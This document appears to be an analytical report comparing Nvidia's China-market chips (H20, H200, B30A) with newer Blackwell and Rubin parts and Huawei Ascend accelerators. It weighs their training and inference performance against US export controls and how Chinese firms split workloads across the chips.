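During training, each read of the parameters serves thousands of tokens at once, so the arithmetic intensity is far above the crossover. The model reads a passage and predicts each next token, at a cost of about two operations per parameter. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change costs about four more. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

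6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and achieves 40 percent utilisation, meaning the chips do useful work at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. H20s would take about 64 days and H200s about 10. H100s would take as long as H200s because they have the same peak 16-bit speed.

The assumed utilisation is slightly high. DeepSeek reported using about 2.7 million H800 chip-hours for the main training run, which implies about 35 percent utilisation, since the H800 has the same 16-bit speed as the H100. Using that figure would lengthen both estimates by about a seventh. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, but this does not change the comparison because all three chips double their peak speed at that precision.

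A company with 10,000 H20s could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in a little over two months, which is slow but feasible. The H20's lower speed matters more for larger models. A run with ten times as much computation would take 10,000 H200s about three months and 10,000 H20s about 21 months, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

The company could instead buy H20s, but it would need about 67,000 to match the computing speed of 10,000 H200s. At the reported prices of $12,000 to $15,000 per H20 and $27,000 per H200, the H20s would cost $800 million to $1 billion and the H200s $270 million, not counting the extra servers, buildings and electricity the H20s would need. Per dollar, the H200 offers three to almost four times as much computing speed as the H20. Del Sozzo and colleagues, using the chips' estimated release prices, found that it offers about twice as much. But the H20 offers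 1.5 to 1.9 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar at the reported prices.

Adding chips also makes a training run harder to coordinate. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) reports that five H20s could not match the training speed of one H800, and attributes this to the difficulty of training across a large number of H20s. The paper treats five H20s as equal to one H800 in theory, but by Ant's figures they have only three-quarters of its speed, which would explain part of the shortfall. However, the H20's links are fast relative to its arithmetic, so in a cluster of the same size it should spend less of its time waiting for data from other chips, and could well exceed 40 percent utilisation.

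### Long prompts and many users

Some inference is harder on the H20 than serving a single user. Before a model writes anything, it has to process the prompt, a stage called prefill. It can work on all the prompt's tokens together, so each parameter it reads is used for many tokens and the intensity is high, as in training. Liu calculates that a DeepSeek-type model needs about 606 trillion operations for an 8,000-token prompt. At half their peak speed, sixteen H20s would take at least 256 milliseconds, and sixteen H100s about 38. A quarter of a second is a short wait, but the delay grows with the prompt and is much longer for a whole book or a large program.

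Serving many users at once also raises the intensity. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the intensity is twice the number of users, so arithmetic speed starts to limit the H20 at 37 users per chip, the H200 at about 206 and the H100 at about 295.

| Users per chip | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 | 69 |
| 32 | 1,830 | 1,530 | 2,190 |
| 128 | 2,110 | 6,130 | 8,780 |
| 256 | 2,110 | 12,300 | 14,100 |

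The figures are the maximum number of tokens per second that each chip could produce across all its users. They ignore the key-value cache, so they overstate the speed of all three chips, especially with many users. With 32 users, the H200 is only 1.2 times as fast as the H20. With 256, it is 6.7 times as fast, the same ratio as in training. For a company that answers enormous numbers of requests and can accept slow responses, the H200's advantage over the H20 is therefore much larger than its advantage in bandwidth.

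The H20 looks better than this with recent models, partly because long conversations need a large cache. The chip has to read each user's cache separately, so additional users add memory traffic as well as arithmetic.

Second, many large Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer has many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256. Different users' tokens need different experts, so a batch of 64 tokens uses about 87 percent of them. The chips then have to read nearly the whole model from memory, even though they do arithmetic with only a small part of it for each token.

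Liu calculates the combined effect for 64 users with 8,000-token conversations on 16 H20s. Each step takes about 20 milliseconds to read from memory, almost half of it for the cache, and only 3 milliseconds for arithmetic. With each conversation copied to all 16 chips, the system runs out of memory at about 70 users, before arithmetic becomes a problem. Storing each conversation on just one chip raises the limit to about 644. These are calculations rather than measurements, but they explain why engineers working with H20s put so much effort into saving memory.

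### Measured speeds

Ant's engineers ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model based on V3, on their H20s. LMSYS, a research organisation that publishes open-source software for running language models, tested DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s (*Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism*, 2025). Both teams used LMSYS's SGLang system.

| Per server of eight chips | H20 | H100 |
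|---|---|---|
| Prompt length (tokens) | 4,096 | 2,000 |
| Prompt tokens processed per second | 16,500 | 52,300 |
| Tokens generated per second | 5,700 | 22,300 |

The H100 server processed prompts 3.2 times as fast as the H20 server, although the H100's peak arithmetic speed is 6.7 times as high. It generated tokens 3.9 times as fast, which is surprising because the H100 has less memory bandwidth than the H20.

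The tests were run under different conditions. The H20s had prompts twice as long, so they had to read more cache for every token, and LMSYS spread the model over many more chips. Ant also had to meet the speeds it had promised customers. The H20 result comes from its cheapest tier, with 48 users per chip and up to 70 milliseconds per token. Larger batches, where arithmetic matters more, probably explain much of the H100's lead in generation. Still, that lead is a reason not to treat the H20 as equal to the H100 for all inference.

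Ant's other results show the H20 reaching the limit of its arithmetic speed. Each chip generated 423 tokens per second with 12 users, 675 with 32 and 714 with 48. Going from 32 to 48 users raised total output by only 6 percent and slowed the service for everyone.

Ant also used speculative decoding, in which a small predictor drafts several tokens and the full model checks them in one pass. This speeds up output by using computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle. With one user, longer drafts raised the H20's output from 43 to 52 tokens per second. With 32 users per chip, they cut it from 675 to 554, because the processor was already busy and rejected drafts wasted computation.

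Better software has continued to improve the H20's performance. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running a newer DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on H20s, which it says "remain widely deployed". Eight 141 GB H20s serving one user generated up to 271 tokens per second. The best reported result on Nvidia's much newer B300 was 383.7 tokens per second, 1.42 times as fast, although the B300 has about 45.6 times the peak arithmetic throughput at the precisions each system used. The B300 figure came from another source, so it may not reflect equally careful tuning.

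That H20 record is for a server with almost no load. The eight chips had room for only one user with a million-token conversation. LMSYS recommends splitting the model across two servers, which allows four such conversations at once but lowers the speed for one user to between 150 and 174 tokens per second. Processing prompts also remained slow, with four servers containing a total of 32 H20s taking 43.7 seconds to process a million tokens.

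### Reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly improve trained models through reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempts at a problem, such as a mathematics question or a coding task, and a program or another model scores them. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Generating these attempts, which are called rollouts, is the same work as inference, although it is part of training.

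By a rough calculation, rollouts can take up about two-thirds of the chip time, though they account for a quarter of the arithmetic. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. But if four H100s share a 70-billion-parameter model and together generate 32 attempts at 32 percent of peak bandwidth, as in the *RPU* tests, each token takes about 2 milliseconds of chip time to generate and, at 40 percent utilisation, about 1.1 milliseconds to train on. Rollouts take a larger share if the developer discards some of the attempts.

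Companies can use different chips for rollouts and parameter updates. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) explains that recent systems separate the two, and that the largest jobs increasingly need chips from several clusters. In these asynchronous systems, one group of chips keeps generating rollouts while another updates the model, so the rollouts may come from a slightly old version. Rollouts can tolerate slower connections to the rest of the system than ordinary training can, because the chips generating them only need to send back text and occasionally receive new parameters.

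*AReaL-Hex* tested this division with the H800 and the H20, which Chinese companies had been able to buy legally at different times. Per dollar, the H20 generated 2.72 times as many tokens as the H800, while the H800 trained on 3.12 times as many as the H20. A mixed cluster of 24 H800s and 24 H20s outperformed clusters with only one type of chip, including one with 88 H20s. Most of the H20's advantage in generating tokens presumably comes from its lower price, since its memory is only 19 percent faster than the H800's.

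The H200 would pair better with the H20 than the H800 does, because it matches the H800's arithmetic speed and has faster links and more memory. A company with a large stock of H20s could use them to generate the attempts and reserve a smaller number of H200s for the updates. The H20s would then contribute to training advanced models, even though BIS set its 2023 limits to keep out chips useful for that purpose.

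Reinforcement learning also makes the distinction between training and inference in Beijing's reported policy harder to apply. A company can truthfully call a job training even if its H200s spend most of their time generating text. Officials who want to protect the market for domestic inference chips might object, since those chips could generate the text instead.

### Chinese models trained on either chip

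There is little public evidence of Chinese models trained on H20s or H200s. The *AReaL-Hex* experiments are among the clearest documented cases of training on H20s, but they tested a method and did not produce a well-known model. No major Chinese developer appears to have named a model it trained from scratch on either chip. DeepSeek, which has been unusually open about its hardware, used H800s for V3 and R1.

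This makes economic sense for the H20, because companies that already had H800s would normally use those for training and save the H20s for serving customers, as Ant does. But companies have good reasons to say little about which American chips they use, so some may have trained models on H20s without announcing it.

The H200's absence is even weaker evidence, because ByteDance and Tencent received the first reported deliveries only in August 2026. Ten thousand H200s could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about 10 days, but preparing the data, running smaller experiments and testing the finished model usually take months. The first Chinese models trained on licensed H200s may therefore not appear until 2027.

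## The gap to current Nvidia chips and the proposals for Blackwell parts

When the first Chinese models trained on licensed H200s appear, perhaps in 2027, American developers will be using chips one or two generations newer. Nvidia began selling Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, in large numbers around the start of 2025. It then released an improved version, Blackwell Ultra, and scheduled the next generation, Vera Rubin, for the second half of 2026. The H200 does 8-bit arithmetic about 40 percent as fast as a Blackwell Ultra chip and 11 percent as fast as a Rubin chip.

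### Blackwell Ultra and Rubin specifications

| | H20 | H200 | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 148 | 989 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| 4-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | None | None | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 141 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8 | 22 |
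| Link speed (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Chips linked as one system | 8 | 8 | 72 | 72 |
| Rated power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,400 | About 1,800 |

The table gives dense speeds, as in the earlier comparison of the H20 and H200. For a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, Nvidia lists an 8-bit speed of 720,000 trillion operations per second, which appears to be the figure with sparsity, so the table uses half of it. The 4-bit speed and power come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for Rubin in inference, but CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* describes that as an "effective" speed and gives 35,000 trillion as the dense speed. Rubin's power, taken from 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, is the least certain number here.

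Hopper chips such as the H200 cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers, so they run 4-bit models at their 8-bit speed at best. For developers who can accept 4-bit precision, Blackwell Ultra is 7.6 times as fast as the H200, and Rubin is almost 18 times as fast.

### The gap at three dates

The next table shows the figures for the best Nvidia chip on the American market divided by those for the best chip Nvidia could sell to China.

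| | Late 2025: H20 and Blackwell Ultra | Early 2026: H200 and Blackwell Ultra | Late 2026: H200 and Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed | 16.9 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 8-bit speed per dollar | About 3.3 | About 1.7 | Unknown |
| 8-bit operations per unit of energy | 4.8 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Link speed | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Chips linked as one system | 9 | 9 | 9 |

By approving the H200, the US government cut the gap in 8-bit speed between Nvidia's top chip and the best one it could sell to China from about 17 times to 2.5. Rubin widens the gap again to almost nine times, but this will take time to affect most developers because many American data centres will run on Blackwell chips for years. A company using Blackwell Ultra in late 2026 has the same advantage over the H200 as it had in January.

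The gap also depends on numerical precision. Rubin's 16-bit speed is only four times the H200's, because Nvidia put most of the improvement into 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. A laboratory that still trains mainly in 16 bits would gain much less from Rubin than one that trains in 8 bits.

### Why cost, energy and links matter

A company with slower chips can buy more of them. It would need about 25,000 H200s to match the 8-bit speed of 10,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, and about 88,000 to match 10,000 Rubins. Whether that is practical depends on how much the chips cost, how much electricity they use and how well they work together.

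Rubin's advantage in cost per operation is unknown without a price, but a Rubin chip would offer more 8-bit speed per dollar than a Blackwell Ultra chip unless it cost at least 3.5 times as much.

A chip's energy efficiency determines how much computing a data centre can do with a fixed power supply. Nvidia describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips and a total 8-bit speed of 700 million trillion operations per second. An H200 draws nearly 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so 100 megawatts would run about 78,000 H200s, before accounting for cooling. Their total speed would be 155 million trillion operations per second, making the Rubin data centre about 4.5 times as fast. Nvidia claims larger gains for inference. A data sheet from PNY, which sells Nvidia's hardware, lists ten times as many tokens per megawatt for Rubin as for Blackwell on one Chinese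 model, though Nvidia presumably picked a favourable case.

The number of linked chips matters because chips exchange data much faster within a linked group than over the network between groups. In a typical H200 cluster, the network is about a ninth as fast as the links. A server with eight linked H200s has 1.1 terabytes of memory, while a rack of 72 linked Blackwell Ultra chips has about 20. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so it needs at least two H200 servers, and the chips in each have to keep waiting for data from the other. The same model fits on one Blackwell rack and leaves about 18 terabytes free for users' conversations.

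In LMSYS's tests with H20s, splitting a model across two servers instead of one cut the speed for a single user by 36 to 45 percent. A developer can reduce such losses with careful software, but buying more H200s does not enlarge the group of eight chips within each server.

### The estimates by Del Sozzo and colleagues

Del Sozzo and colleagues gathered specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between the mid-2000s and 2025. They calculated each chip's TPP and worked out which chips successive US rules allowed Nvidia to export. They then compared the fastest exportable chips with the B300, the version of Blackwell Ultra that Nvidia sells in eight-chip servers. The B300's TPP is 23.6 times the H20's and 3.54 times the H200's.

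They found the same gap of 3.54 under the original 2022 rules, because the H800 has the same TPP as the H200. By this measure, the H200 approval returned the controls to about their 2022 level.

These ratios are higher than the 16.9 and 2.5 in the table above because TPP counts a chip's highest-scoring bit length, which for the B300 is 4 bits:

14,000 trillion operations per second × 4 bits = 56,000

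At 8 bits the B300 scores only about 36,000, or 2.3 times the H200. The version in 72-chip racks is slightly faster, which explains the 2.5 figure. The estimate of 3.54 is therefore too high for 8-bit work and too low for work that a developer can do in 4 bits, where the B300 performs about seven times as many operations per second as the H200.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also estimate that the B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. Counting only 8-bit speed reduces these ratios to the 3.3 and 1.7 in the table. The prices are the weakest part of the study, because Nvidia rarely publishes them and large customers negotiate their own. The researchers had to leave about a third of the chips out of their price analysis and inferred the B300's price from the price of a whole server. A Chinese buyer who paid $66,000 for an H200, as in the university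 procurement of October 2026, would also get far less for the money than these ratios imply.

The researchers doubt that export controls can keep such a gap open for long. They cite Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to stop rival industries from developing in the United States and continental Europe. But those industries took decades to develop, and even a three-year delay is longer than a generation of Nvidia chips.

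### The B30A

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia was developing a Blackwell chip for China, tentatively called the B30A, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Develops China-Focused Blackwell AI Chip* (2025). The B30A would have one processor die instead of the B300's two, and about half the computing speed. Briefly's *Nvidia reportedly plotting cut-down B300 for Chinese market* used the Reuters report to estimate the B30A's 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth.

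| | H200 | B30A (estimated) | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| 4-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | None | 7,000 | 14,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 141 | 144 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.8 | 4 | 8 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 28,000 | 56,000 |

On these figures, the B30A would have slower memory than the H200 and do 8-bit arithmetic only about 14 percent faster. Its big advantage would be in 4-bit arithmetic. The H200 approval therefore gave Chinese developers who train at 8 or 16 bits most of what the B30A would have offered.

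Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, argued that the B30A would offer buyers roughly the same capabilities as the B300, because it would have half the performance at reportedly half the price. Two B30As would have the same total speed, memory and bandwidth as one B300. They would exchange data over external links rather than inside a single package, and the buyer would need more server space and networking. This would be inconvenient but would hardly prevent a large training run, which already uses thousands of chips.

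BIS introduced performance density in 2023 to deal with this problem, but its January 2026 ceilings do not limit it. The B30A's estimated TPP is above the ceiling of 21,000, but Nvidia could bring it below by slowing the chip's 4-bit arithmetic by slightly more than a quarter. Nvidia would also have to sell the chip to American customers to satisfy the 50 percent cap. This is plausible, since Tom's Hardware noted earlier rumours of a similar chip, the B300A, for the general market.

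Jensen Huang wanted China to keep depending on American hardware. The B30A, as a better chip, should serve that purpose better than the H20, but only if Beijing let it in. In October 2025 Huang said Nvidia had not applied for licences because the Chinese had "made it very clear that they don't want Nvidia to be there right now" (Evertiq's *Trump-Xi meeting leaves Nvidia Blackwell chips off the table* (2025)). Beijing's later treatment of the H200 suggests that a better chip would not have changed its position.

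Adamson and colleagues objected that selling the B30A in "meaningful volumes" would depart from the administration's own strategy of denying powerful AI computing to rivals. The type of volume limit would also matter. If the government limited the number of chips each customer could buy, as it reportedly did for the H200, a licence for B30As would provide half as much computing as one for the same number of B300s. If it limited total TPP instead, the size of each chip would make no difference to the computing sold. American customers would also have reason to object to large sales, because two B30As would use about as much silicon and memory as one B300.

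President Trump rejected selling Blackwell chips to China in November 2025, saying that only the United States would have the most advanced chips (Tom's Hardware's *Trump says no Blackwell chips to be sold to China*).

### Trump's remark and a rolling lag

During a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump suggested that Blackwell chips might go to China after all. He told Fox News that he would let Nvidia sell them "in two years or three years" because it would have something better by then (The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*). He called the H200 "old now" and said Blackwell would be obsolete in another year. On 29 November he said two new Nvidia chips would soon make Blackwell obsolete, but he again opposed giving rivals access to it (The Free Press Journal's *'We Want To Protect Our Geniuses'*).

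It's hard to infer a clear policy from these remarks. If a chip may go to China once Nvidia has replaced it, Blackwell could qualify as soon as Rubin is widely available, probably in 2027. A two-year wait from the interview would end in November 2028, and a three-year wait would end after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

Still, the remarks point to a rolling lag, a policy under which China may buy whatever was the best American chip a fixed number of years earlier. If chip speed doubles at a steady rate, the gap stays the same:

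gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed doubles every 1.43 years, which is growth of about 62 percent a year. At that rate, the best chip is 2.6 times as fast as one that lags it by two years and 4.3 times as fast as one that lags by three. A fixed lag keeps the gap constant because the permitted chip improves as fast as the best one, whereas under a fixed ceiling the permitted chip stays the same and the gap grows at the full annual rate.

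Under a three-year lag, the permitted chip would improve in jumps, each time another generation became old enough to export. The table applies this lag to Nvidia's recent and planned chips. Trump has not proposed this schedule.

| Year of permission | Chip | Year introduced | 8-bit speed compared with the H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 2.5 times |
| 2029 | Rubin | 2026 | 8.8 times |
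| 2030 | Rubin Ultra | 2027 (planned) | About 18 times |

The last row assumes that Rubin Ultra doubles Rubin's speed, as 3DTested says Nvidia intends. Under the January 2026 ceiling, the fastest chip a Chinese company could buy in 2030 would still be at most about a third faster than the H200.

Someone who mainly wants American companies to stay ahead might accept a rolling lag, because it preserves their lead in chip speed. A rolling lag is much less attractive to someone who worries about what China could do with a given amount of computing power, for example in weapons design, because it only delays when China can buy that much computing power.

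### The RTX 6000D and RTX Pro 5500

In mid-2025, Nvidia launched the RTX 6000D, a weaker version of an existing card, to comply with US export limits. Large Chinese companies considered it expensive for its performance and hoped the US government would allow something better. Nvidia has since discontinued the card, and its price in China has doubled, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

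Demand is much stronger for the RTX Pro 5500, a professional workstation card with similar performance. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Chinese customers had ordered more than 6 million. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over half of them, at about $11,400 per card. The export limits are looser for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, which may explain how a workstation card can comply even when internet companies order millions of them.

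The companies reportedly want the cards mainly for inference. Workstation cards usually exchange data through the computer's expansion slots, at roughly a seventh of the speed of the H200's links. This is a serious handicap in training, but a model small enough to run inference on one card needs no links, and a company can serve more users by adding cards that work independently.

Nvidia may supply only a small share of the cards its partners have requested. One of Reuters' sources said it had told them to expect 5 to 10 percent, which would be 300,000 to 600,000 of the 6 million ordered. Another said Nvidia could make no more than 3 million for the whole world in 2027. The company is expected to use much of its capacity at TSMC for Rubin, which it sells to customers building large data centres.

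The orders probably exaggerate demand too, because a company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for ten times what it needs. Deliveries of 5 to 10 percent would still be worth about $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion, more than Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in its best quarter of 2026. Nvidia told customers to expect samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from early 2027.

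## How Chinese firms combine imported and domestic chips

The RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies have ordered for inference could also speed up training. If a company moves some of its inference to these cards, it can train on the better chips it had been using for inference. Domestic chips can free up imported ones in the same way, so the effect of a shipment depends partly on which chips the buyer already owns.

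### How an inference chip adds training compute

Suppose a company owns 10,000 H800s and 10,000 Ascend 910Cs, a Huawei accelerator. All the Ascends and half the H800s serve users, and the other 5,000 H800s train models. This would be a large developer, since DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company then receives 5,000 new chips while its inference work stays the same:

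H800s released = new chips × (new chip's inference speed ÷ H800's inference speed)

The result cannot exceed 5,000, the number of H800s doing inference.

When a chip serves few users, memory bandwidth determines how fast it generates tokens. The H20 has 1.19 times the H800's bandwidth, so about 4,200 H20s could free up all 5,000 H800s. In tests by Ant Group and LMSYS with many users per chip, the H20 generated tokens about a quarter as fast as the H100, which has the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as the H800. At that rate, 5,000 H20s would free up about 1,300 H800s.

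Nvidia lists the RTX Pro 6000D among the chips that can run DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller version of DeepSeek's V4 model. The table's assumption that an RTX card does inference a third as fast as an H800 is a guess.

| 5,000 new chips | Their work | H800s released | Training capacity afterwards, in H800s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 5,000 |
| H20 | Training | 0 | 5,750 |
| H20 | Inference, many users per chip | 1,300 | 6,300 |
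| H20 | Inference, few users per chip | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| RTX card | Inference | 1,700 | 6,700 |
| H200 | Training | 0 | 10,000 |

If the company uses the H20s for inference, it gains 1.7 to 6.7 times as much training capacity as it would by training on them. In the best case, 5,000 H20s add as much training capacity as 5,000 H200s, although an H200 does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as an H20.

The gain disappears if the company uses the new chips to serve more users instead. It may also be smaller if the H800s that served users are spread across data centres without the fast networks that training needs. And if all the H800s were already training, the new chips could free up only Ascends.

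### The Ascend 910C and 950

The 910C has two processor dies in one package. *Ascend to Science* (2026) lists each die with a peak 16-bit speed of 378.9 trillion operations per second, 64 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and *AMLA* (2025) gives the same memory figures. The table doubles these per-die figures to describe the whole chip. The 950 figures come from the roadmap Huawei presented in September 2025, when it planned to release the 950PR in early 2026 and the 950DT at the end of 2026.

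| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 758 | Unknown | Unknown | 989 |
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | About 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit floating point | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 128 | 144 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

Performance figures for Huawei's Ascend chips are less reliable than those for Nvidia's. Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for the 910B, the 910C's predecessor, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), which uses an estimate of about 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second. *Ascend to Science* gives a figure of 295 trillion for the same chip.

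The 910C performs well in inference, at least in Huawei's own tests. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on a system of 384 linked 910Cs. The next table compares the results with those from the earlier H20 and H100 tests.

| Per chip | H20 | Ascend 910C | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens processed per second | 2,060 | 6,690 | 6,540 |
| Tokens generated per second | 710 | 1,940 | 2,790 |

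Prompt lengths, response times and software differed between the tests, so small gaps mean little. But the 910C generated tokens 2.7 times as fast as the H20, which is hard to explain by test conditions alone. A company with enough 910Cs has little need for H20s in this kind of work.

### Why training is harder

The best measurements of training on the 910C come from *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. The institute's engineers post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Post-training adjusts a finished model for a new purpose, in this case solving planning and logistics problems. The engineers achieved 11.67 percent utilisation with publicly available software settings and 34.22 percent after extensive tuning.

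DeepSeek achieved about 35 percent when it trained V3 on H800s. At those rates, a well-tuned 910C does about three-quarters as much useful training work as an H800, and a 910C with the original settings does about a quarter as much. The comparison is rough because V4-Pro and V3 are different models.

Much of the difficulty was in the software. Developers program Ascends through CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. Ordinary matrix multiplication ran well, keeping the 910C's matrix units 85 to 95 percent busy. The worst delays came from newer parts of DeepSeek's design. One step in training its sparse attention, a method that lets the model read only selected parts of a long text, took 17 percent of the computing time while the arithmetic units that handled it were mostly idle.

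The engineers had to rewrite such operations for the Ascend. CUDA programmers can often start from published code, and AI coding tools were trained on far more CUDA examples than Ascend ones. Ascend programmers also have to write the code that schedules each operation. A company that keeps changing its model's design would have to repeat some of this work each time.

Number formats add to the 910C's disadvantage. It supports 8-bit integers but not 8-bit floating-point numbers, which cover a much wider range of sizes. Integers are good enough for inference, and accuracy in the CloudMatrix384 tests was comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service. Training involves very large and very small values together, which makes 8-bit integers risky. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit floating point, and the H800's peak speed in that format is 2.6 times the 910C's 16-bit peak. The 950 should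 remove this disadvantage.

Huawei is strong at linking chips. The 384 chips in its system exchange data between servers almost as fast as within one, whereas Nvidia's H800 and H200 servers link only eight chips. Communication still took 52 percent of the processors' time in the Shenzhen team's early tests. Each die had only 64 GB of memory, so the engineers had to split the model across many dies, which then had to exchange partial results.

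In the earlier example, if the H800s were all training already, 5,000 H20s could take over the work of about 1,800 Ascends, judging by how fast each chip generates text. Those Ascends would add the equivalent of about 1,400 H800s to training if the company tuned its software well, but only about 470 with the original settings. Training on the H20s instead would add the equivalent of 750, so the company would gain from the swap only if it had good Ascend software.

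### Training runs on domestic chips

Huawei has trained large models on its own hardware. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30.0 percent utilisation on about 6,000 Ascend chips for a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters. But Huawei chose the model's dimensions to suit its chips and had its own engineers write the software, advantages that other developers cannot count on.

DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware, and went back to Nvidia chips for training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Huawei sent engineers to help. Neither company has publicly explained whether the chips, the connections between them or the software caused the failures.

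Reliability matters more as a training run grows, because one failed chip can stop all the others. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. After each one, the developer has to return to the last saved copy of the model. If a cluster of the same size failed three times as often, it would stop about every hour. There seems to be no comparable public count for a large Ascend cluster, so it is unclear how much of the gap between Ascend and Nvidia chips in training comes from failures.

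| Model | Reported use of Ascends | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei, 2025) | Full training on about 6,000 | Completed |
| DeepSeek R2 (2025) | Attempted training | Failed, then moved to Nvidia chips |
| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | Some training, amount unknown | Released |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Shenzhen, mid-2026) | Post-training on about 1,000 | Completed |
| DeepSeek V5 (planned for 2027) | Main training hardware | Not yet known |

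Huawei said its chips did some of the training for DeepSeek's V4, according to *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. DeepSeek has confirmed less. Its technical report describes tests on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware of its method for dividing experts among chips, according to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), but this does not establish which chips trained the model.

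*Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) attributes the figure of about 1,000 chips for V4-Pro to the Shenzhen government. Post-training usually takes far less computation than the original training, so the result provides little evidence about whether a training run can last for months on many thousands of Ascend chips.

DeepSeek's V5 model would be a much better test. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that DeepSeek plans to train it mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to unnamed industry sources and adds that DeepSeek has so far used Ascend chips mainly for inference.

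DeepSeek may also have trouble getting enough chips. According to a leaked transcript that the company has not confirmed, founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei accelerators and received 16,000. If those were 910Cs running at the Shenzhen team's best utilisation, they could complete a training run the size of V3's in about nine days and one ten times as large in about three months. So 16,000 chips are enough to train a serious model, but a developer hoping to match the largest American runs would want many more.

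### How the largest companies divide the work

In 2026, Chinese firms usually trained models on Nvidia chips and used domestic chips for a growing share of inference. Tom's Hardware attributes this description to an unnamed source who spoke to the Financial Times. Domestic chips became easier to use for inference that April, when Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, supported V4 from the day of its release. TrendForce notes that chips other than Nvidia's had usually taken months to support a new model.

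- **ByteDance** used Ascend 910Bs mainly for inference in 2024, according to Reuters, which reported that September that the company also planned to train a model on them. ByteDance denied the plan.
- **Alibaba** had begun training smaller models on chips it designed itself by September 2025, The Information reported, but still used Nvidia's for its most advanced work.
- **Tencent** told investors in August 2025 that it had enough chips for training and several options for inference.
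- **DeepSeek** returned to Nvidia chips for training after the R2 failures and continued to use Ascends for inference.

None of these companies has published how many chips it assigns to each task, so outsiders cannot calculate how many imported chips the domestic ones have freed for other work.

The Chinese government's July 2026 guidance, to use H200s for training and favour domestic chips for inference, broadly matched what companies were already doing. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Allow NVIDIA H200 Imports* (2026) cites a stricter account, in which the H200s could be used only for training. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) adds that companies could use the H200s only on public data, not on sensitive data such as customer information. A company would presumably need other chips to train on its users' conversations.

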